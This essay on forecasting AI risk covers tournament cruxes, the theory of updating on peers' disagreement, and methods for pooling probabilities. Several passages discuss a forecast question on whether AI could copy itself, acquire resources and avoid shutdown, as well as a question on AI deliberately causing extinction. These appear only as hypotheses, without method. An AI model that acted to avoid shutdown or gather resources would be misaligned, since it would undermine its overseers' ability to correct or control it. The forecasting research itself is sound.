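One question was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. These are two participants' forecasts, under the aliases the institute gave them.

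| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

By the formula, the answer is worth about 1.4% of the maximum to Yael and about 0.01% to Blake.

The institute needed a single probability of a yes to calculate whether the answer would bring the two closer together, so it took the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The gap would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 after a no, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

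Yael has no reason to expect even this much convergence. If the chance of a yes is 31.5%, as Yael believes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because people can't predict which way their own forecasts will move. If the chance is 15%, as Blake believes, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected convergence therefore depends on Yael overestimating the chance of a yes. If the two do move closer, it will probably be because METR finds nothing alarming and Yael worries less.

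### The strongest cruxes and what has happened since

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the strongest cruxes and to two questions about AI's abilities. Without this information, the groups' median probabilities of catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

| Question, due by about 2030 | Chance of a yes: concerned | Chance of a yes: skeptics | Catastrophe if yes: concerned | Catastrophe if yes: skeptics |
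|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% risk | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
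| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. News that the safety researchers had become less worried would greatly change the concerned group's views but not the median skeptic's. The METR question was the best at bringing opponents together, ranking first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions.

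The mathematics question now appears to have resolved as yes, because its list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and OpenAI has solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. The skeptics had considered this twice as likely as the concerned group had. They had also given a slightly higher chance, 70% against 65%, that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030. So these skeptics did not simply expect less from AI, and the mathematical result does little to settle the argument about danger. The median concerned participant had even said that a yes would lower their forecast.

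AI has not yet overtaken the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters scored better than bots in four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the differences was not statistically significant. The gap was larger in the last comparison than in the first, and the professionals still led individual bots in 2026.

The METR question stays open until the end of 2030. AI can now complete much longer tasks than in 2023, which makes the first two abilities more plausible. The third is harder to judge because its wording is vague. A model that rented servers under several names would be difficult to shut down, but breaking into secured data centres would take far more skill.

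Six questions had no value as cruxes to the median person on either side. One was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Another was whether the American government would require AI systems to be tested before release, even though the two sides disagreed strongly about how likely this was. The concerned group gave it 80% and the skeptics 10%.

These rankings are fragile, because each group had only 11 members and conditional forecasts are hard to make. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on a nearly identical version.

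### Agreement about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
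| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group therefore gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the skeptics gave 30%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

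Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about timing. The skeptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They put the chance of that last possibility by 2100 at 20.4%, while the concerned group put it at 4%.

Timing explains only part of the agreement, because the survey widened the set of outcomes as well as extending the period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, it was 4.6 times the skeptics' by the same date and 1.3 times over a thousand years. Measured by these ratios, most of the agreement came from including outcomes that leave many people alive. In percentage points, however, the gap grew from 20 to 27 when the outcomes were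 widened, and fell to 10 only when the period was extended. The groups still disagreed greatly about whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, which the concerned group gave 12% and the skeptics 0.02%.

### METR's pilot on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot on what would change forecasters' minds about AI speeding up its own development. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting whether progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

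| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded on month-long projects, most of the disagreement would disappear, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. Better scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would change neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

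The pilot also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised these forecasts by similar factors when told to assume that progress had become three or ten times as fast, so the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that. Like Ben after he accepts that AI will have the ability, the superforecasters still doubted that the extreme events would happen, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent them.

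There were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could change these medians considerably. The results also describe how participants think they would react, and nobody has yet observed whether they would react that way.

### Common ground between AI 2027 and its critics

Some opponents have looked for agreement instead of trying to persuade each other. In July 2025, people who had written *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" met at a two-day workshop, searched for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

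The statement has 11 points, about half of them on policy. Both sides support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and not giving AI control of critical systems. They also agree that AI will resemble earlier technologies until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. If strong AGI arrived within ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would stop calling AI a normal technology. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

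The two sides disagree about the longer term. The median dates for strong AGI on the *AI 2027* side ran from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. If both sides expect much the same world for the next few years, events in those years will not show who is right.

Forecasts that opponents agree on can also be wrong. All the signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Ten months after they signed, that already looked wrong, at least in mathematics. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2026, at least some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had probably abandoned that view.

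The two sides disagree even about what the cruxes are. Scott Alexander treats AI's ability to improve itself as a central question. Narayanan and Kapoor, responding to him in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, barely discuss it because they think the main limits on AI lie outside the technology, where better design can't remove them.

A product that people can adopt easily may be a more useful test. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be evidence about how quickly AI can spread, as well as what it can do.

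### Why people moved so little

In a survey at the end of the 2023 project, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so basic ignorance of the arguments can't explain why they still disagreed. But the survey can't show whether participants knew the arguments before the project, and so had little reason to change their minds on hearing them again, or learned them during it and found them weak. Some participants also felt that the other side had misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

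Measuring changes of opinion in percentage points can make a skeptic look stubborn even when both sides respond equally to the evidence, because they start from different probabilities. Suppose both sides accept that some piece of evidence is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. That evidence should move a concerned person from 25% to 40%, and a skeptic from 0.1% to 0.2%.

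Conditional forecasts can separate disagreement about starting probabilities from disagreement about how to read the evidence. Yael's odds of catastrophe would be 1.8 times as high after a yes on the METR question as after a no, while Blake's would be 1.1 times as high. So they disagree about what the finding would mean as well as about the starting probability. The median skeptic would react far more strongly than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1%.

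The answers also suggest different standards of proof. The skeptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, which the concerned group gave more weight. If most people who had thought carefully about AI alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 2%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. But the concerned group would choose the experts who judged that solution, so the skeptics may have distrusted those experts rather than the theory. Asking the question with a neutral panel could show which explanation is right.

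The institute chose people with opposing views and left out those in between, who might have been easier to persuade. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far two ordinary forecasters, such as Anna and Ben, would change their views. Measuring that would require an experiment with participants from the whole range of opinion, some assigned at random to talk to an opponent.

The forecasters may still be stubborn, because they can promise to update and then not do it. In 2030 the institute can ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and compare them with what they said they would believe. There is some early evidence against stubbornness, at least in the concerned group. Most of its members had said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to AI.

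## How far to move toward a skeptic

The people in those experiments barely changed their minds, but that doesn't show whether they should have. Suppose Anna gives a milestone a 60% chance and learns that Ben, who is as well informed as she is, gives it 10%. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about how she should respond. One of the earliest results implies that, under certain conditions, she and Ben should end up with the same probability.

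### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A prior is the probability a person would give before learning anything the other might not know. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

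Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then find separate, independent evidence. When Anna says 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, Ben can work out that her evidence multiplied the odds by 6. When Ben says 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, Anna can work out that his evidence multiplied them by 4/9. Each can now combine everything:

1/4 × 6 × 4/9 = 2/3

Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40%, so both should now say 40%, although neither has described any evidence.

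*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains why the result holds more generally. Take all the situations in which it is common knowledge that Anna says X and Ben says Y. Anna says X in every one of them, whatever she privately knows, so someone with her prior who knew only that one of these situations was real would also say X. By the same reasoning, someone with Ben's prior would say Y. If Anna and Ben have the same prior, these two people would be doing the same calculation, so X must equal Y.

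Cowen and Hanson also show that several of the theorem's assumptions can be weakened. If Anna and Ben aren't certain they understood each other, but each thinks a misunderstanding is unlikely, the gap between their forecasts should be correspondingly small. They can also be biased, as long as each can treat their own first impressions as data and correct for the bias, as the head of a company does with reports from staff.

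If an exchange met these conditions, Anna could not predict whether Ben's next forecast would be higher or lower than her last one. In real arguments, people can usually predict the direction. For example, if Anna comes down to 55%, she can be fairly sure that Ben's next forecast will be below 55%.

The strongest objection to applying Aumann's theorem to forecasts of AI is that it assumes a common prior, which Anna and Ben may not have. If she has always trusted recent trends and he has always trusted the longer history of technology, they could disagree even after sharing all their evidence.

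Cowen and Hanson reply that people should ask where their priors came from. Perhaps Ben expects slow progress because he trained in robotics, and Anna expects fast progress because she trained in software. If they would have had each other's priors had they swapped careers, neither has much reason to prefer their own.

Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreement comes from people assuming that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise this self-flattery in others, so Cowen and Hanson call most disagreement dishonest, by which they mean that people break a standard they hold others to, not that they lie.

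But a disagreement about AI need not involve self-flattery. Ben could think Anna is generally the better reasoner and still believe that new technologies usually disappoint. Anna might also have good evidence that she forecasts AI better than he does. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion or an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments. But they admit that people can choose whichever signs count against their opponents, and offer no general method.

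### Equal weight and its critics

Other philosophers start from a case in which the two people are known to be equally reliable. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. In past disagreements, each has been right equally often. Christensen concludes that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He similarly concludes that two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good Brier scores should move toward each other if one gives rain a 55% chance and the other gives it 45%.

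Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, under which you should give someone's conclusion the same weight as your own if you consider them as good as you at judging the question. Elga imagines two friends who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them, Anna, stays 70% sure that she is right whenever this happens. After ten such disagreements, she will believe that she was right about seven times and conclude that she is the better judge. Elga considers it absurd for her to conclude this when nobody has checked any of the results.

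Christensen uses a case of two doctors to challenge the view that both sides of a disagreement can be reasonable. One doctor gives a diagnosis a 65% probability and the other gives it 35%, because the first puts more weight on simplicity and the second on fit with the data. If the diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment, it is hard for the first doctor to justify ordering it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's view just as well. Anna and Ben are in a similar position if they differ only in how they weigh trends against history. If Anna thinks Ben's weighting is as good as hers, she has no reason to stay at 60%.

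Elga acknowledges that the equal weight view seems to require people to give up their convictions wherever informed people disagree. This is less worrying for forecasts than for yes-or-no beliefs, since a person who moves from 60% to 35% still has an opinion they can act on. The philosopher Weatherson points out that the view is itself disputed. So anyone who follows it should apparently have doubts about it too, although they could still use it as a rule of thumb.

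The strongest objection to the equal weight view is that it gives a mistake as much weight as a correct reading of the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports Anna's 60%, and Ben says 10% because he made a mistake. Anna would still have to move halfway toward him. Elga describes an alternative, the "right reasons" view, which he links to the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Under this view, whoever read the evidence correctly can keep their forecast. Kelly later defended the total evidence view, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what the disagreement reveals. Anna should then move somewhat, because Ben's forecast is some evidence that she made a mistake, but she may not have to move halfway.

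Anna and Ben can both use Kelly's view as an excuse not to move, because each believes they read the evidence correctly. The view is most useful when an outsider could confirm that one of them made a mistake. If Ben's 10% relies on METR's finding that AI slowed programmers by 19%, Anna can point out that the trial used tools from early 2025. If she can say only that he gives trends too little weight, she is just repeating their disagreement.

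Anna should also judge Ben's reliability before she considers his answer to the disputed question. If she marks him down because he said 10%, she is assuming that she is right in order to prove it. The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Christensen discusses, thinks that a conflict of opinion can by itself defeat a person's trust in someone else. Some answers are absurd enough to count against the person who gives them. Elga, for example, would stop trusting a weather forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants.

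### Combining 60% and 10%

Even if Anna accepts equal weight, she needs a formula for applying it, and *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* argues that several obvious ones are untenable.

The choice of formula hardly matters in Christensen's restaurant bill case, which opens *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009), because most formulas put the two equally confident friends at even odds. It matters more when one person's estimate is 60% and the other's is 10%.

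| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 35% |
| Average of log odds | 29% |
| Average of log odds, Anna weighted three to one | 44% |
| Average of log odds, Ben weighted three to one | 18% |

The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Anna's log odds are 0.405 and Ben's are −2.197. Their average is −0.896, which converts to a probability of 29%. With three times as much weight on Anna, the average is 0.75 × 0.405 + 0.25 × (−2.197) = −0.245, which converts to 44%.

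The last two rows also show what happens if Anna and Ben each give their own view three times the weight of the other's. Anna ends at 44% and Ben at 18%. They still disagree only because they weight the two views differently, and they can't both deserve the extra weight.

An extreme forecast can move the average of log odds much more than the plain average. If Ben said 0.1% instead of 10%, the plain average would fall from 35% to 30%, while the average of log odds would fall from 29% to about 4%. The log-odds method is better if Ben has strong evidence for such a low number, and worse if he is just overconfident.

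Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds also handle new evidence differently. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) finds that under Elga's version of equal weight, the result can depend on whether a person accounts for the disagreement before or after learning other evidence. Averaging probabilities has the same problem. Suppose Anna and Ben learn something that doubles the odds of the milestone. If they average first and then update, 35% becomes 52%. If they update first, to 75% and 18%, the average is 47%. Averaging their log odds gives 45% in either order.

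Both averages can be too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose Anna and a colleague, Carla, both start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence move each of them to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the two pieces together multiply the odds by 49/9, which gives 84%. Either average would still give 70%, so forecasters sometimes push a pooled forecast toward 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. A common method is to multiply the average log odds by a number greater than 1.

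Extremizing Anna and Ben's pooled forecast with a multiplier of 2 would turn 29% into 14%. That would be correct if they had both started at 50% and found independent evidence. But if they had both started at 20%, the correct answer would be the 40% calculated earlier, so extremizing would move the forecast in the wrong direction. Independent evidence should push the pooled forecast away from the shared starting point, whether or not that is 50%.

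Shared evidence is a reason not to push the pooled forecast at all. If Anna and Carla both reached 70% by reading the same report, Carla's forecast gives Anna no new evidence about the milestone. People who forecast AI read many of the same benchmark results, METR measurements and company announcements. If Anna and Ben agree on what history and trends each imply and differ only in how to weigh them, their pooled forecast should stay between 10% and 60%.

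A group of skeptics should also count for less when they share evidence. If Anna meets ten people who all say 10% and averages the log odds, giving everyone equal weight, including herself, she gets 12%. If she counts the ten as one person because they all rely on the same argument, she gets 29%.

### Using a track record to set the weights

The three-to-one weight was only an example, and a scored record can provide a better weight. Suppose a listener thinks that either Anna's approach to forecasting AI or Ben's is sound, and at first trusts them equally. After each question resolves, the listener multiplies the trust in each person by the probability that person gave to what happened. The correct forecast is then the average of their probabilities, weighted by trust. Averaging their log odds with the same weights is a rule of thumb.

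The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament illustrate this, with the experts in Anna's place and the superforecasters in Ben's. If the questions were independent, the combined ratio of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' is about 65 in the experts' favor. If all four count as one question, the ratio is about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four separate ratios. If the correlation between questions is 0.5, the four are worth 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio is 2.8 to the power of 1.6, or about 5.3.

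| How the four questions count | Ratio | Anna's weight | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 50% | 35% | 29% |
| As one question | 2.8 | 74% | 47% | 43% |
| As 1.6 questions | 5.3 | 84% | 52% | 50% |
| As four questions | 65 | 98.5% | 59% | 59% |

The same four results could justify moving Anna from 60% to 59% or to 43%, depending on how closely related they are. They probably are closely related, so the middle rows are more plausible than the last.

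Even those rows are rough. The probabilities belong to groups, and Anna may be better or worse than the median expert. The groups nearly tied across all 38 resolved questions, so a listener who counted every question would give the two groups similar weights, though the AI questions are more relevant to a forecast about AI.

If Ben's record shows a consistent error, Anna can correct for it instead of giving him less weight. For example, treating his 10% as 25% would raise their combined forecast, an equal average of log odds, from 29% to 41%. If she also gives him less weight because of the same error, she penalises him for it twice.

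### Whether to ignore superforecasters on AI

Some people who work on AI safety argue that superforecasters' opinions about AI should barely change anyone else's. They think superforecasters have mostly been wrong about AI benchmarks, and that many know too little about the technology to argue about it well. They would defer to someone with a good record on the exact subject, to a specialist in a field such as mathematics, where mistakes are easy to expose, or to someone whose sound arguments regularly changed their minds.

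Superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks doesn't justify giving them almost no weight. That would be justified only if the four questions were close to independent, as in the last row of the table. In the two middle rows, the skeptic keeps between 16% and 26% of the weight, which lowers Anna's estimate to between 43% and 52%. The record is also getting old, since superforecasters had moved close to the experts' views on AI's importance by 2026.

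The other two tests are harder to apply fairly. If Anna decides who makes sound arguments about AI by checking whether she agrees with them, she will defer only to people who already share her view. Many questions about AI also depend on politics, regulation and how organisations behave. Superforecasters' records are more relevant to those subjects, and a person who predicted benchmark scores well may have no record on them at all.

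A better reason to limit deference is that it can hide how much independent thought a consensus reflects. Suppose Anna hears Ben's estimate of 10%, moves her own to 44%, and announces only the new number. Carla then averages the two estimates in log odds, with equal weight on each. Because Anna had already given Ben's view one-quarter of the weight in her estimate, Carla ends up giving 62.5% of the weight to Ben's view and 37.5% to Anna's original view. Anna can prevent this by stating both her estimate before she heard from others and her current one.

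The case for deference is strongest when nobody has a good record on the question, as with when AGI will arrive. Informed people disagree about the date by decades, and some argue that everyone should therefore give a substantial chance to both early and late arrival. Many forecasters already do. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

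Averaging two timelines' probabilities for each year is better than averaging their median dates. Suppose Anna's median is 2030 and Ben's is 2050, and Ben gives only a 5% chance by 2030. Averaging the medians gives 2040, which doesn't help a planner judge the next few years. Averaging the probabilities gives a 27.5% chance by 2030, which is high enough to prepare for. A broad timeline should still shift as evidence arrives, rather than keep the same wide range after every new result.

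### AI systems as a further opinion

Anna can also ask an AI system for a forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. One developer built the winning system in less than 150 hours.

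*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares Metaculus's ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

The comparison with superforecasters is less direct. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the newer AI systems answered entirely different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. Wilson's comparison and the Metaculus Cup avoid this problem, although their human entrants are not necessarily the best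 in the world.

For Anna, it matters more whether the AI's forecast is independent of the others she has seen. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of the AI systems see the current market price or crowd forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters' median. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 did worse than the price they had been shown and none demonstrably did better.

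Dominus also compared ForecastBench's basic AI models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems do more research than these models, but an AI forecast can still be largely a copy of the crowd's. If Anna has already taken account of the crowd, she should give such a forecast little extra weight. Several systems built on the same language model may likewise deserve little more weight than one.

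Nobody has rigorously tested how well AI systems forecast over several years, and the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Like people, AI systems have had trouble predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI announced a solution in September.

An AI system is therefore more useful for forecasting a crux that will resolve in a few months than the date of AGI. It is also cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that one company's system produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

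### A procedure for updating

Suppose the milestone is an 80% time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, by the end of 2028. Anna can use the following steps with Ben, or with someone who gives the milestone a 90% chance and thinks she is the skeptic.

1. Restate the claim. Anna describes Ben's view until he agrees with her wording, including the date, the measure and his probability. She also asks for the year by which he would give even odds, because people often answer the two questions inconsistently.

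2. Identify what he doubts. He may think that current methods can't reach the milestone, that progress will slow, or that AI will have little effect on the economy even if it gets there. If he doubts only the economic effect, his 10% answers a different question and she shouldn't average it with her 60%. Here, he expects progress to slow.

3. Find the crux. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. Growth of tenfold a year would take it past 1,200 hours by the end of 2028, while growth of threefold a year would take it to only about 54. Suppose both would give the milestone 80% if the faster pace continued and 5% if the slower one returned. Anna's 60% then implies a 73% chance of the faster pace, and Ben's 10% implies a 7% chance. They should argue about the pace.

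4. Check for new evidence. If Ben knows something that Anna doesn't, she updates on it before averaging anything, and he does the same with her evidence. If he mentions only facts that she has already considered, she leaves her 60% alone for now.

5. Weigh the relevant record. Neither has answered enough scored questions about AI to separate skill from luck. But if Ben relies on long-run base rates, as many superforecasters did in 2022, and Anna relies on recent trends, the tournament gives some support for a weight near three to one in her favour. She should ask whether a neutral person would choose the same weight. If not, equal weight is a safer default.

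6. Move. With a weight of three to one, the average of log odds takes her from 60% to 44%. With equal weight, it takes her to 29%. She doesn't extremize the result, because they have now shared their evidence.

7. Write down what would reverse the move. By the end of 2027, the faster pace would give a horizon of about 120 hours and the slower one about 18. Anna could decide now that a measurement above 100 hours would take her back above 60%, and that one below 25 hours would take her below 20%. Measurements of such long tasks are imprecise, so a result in between should change her forecast much less.
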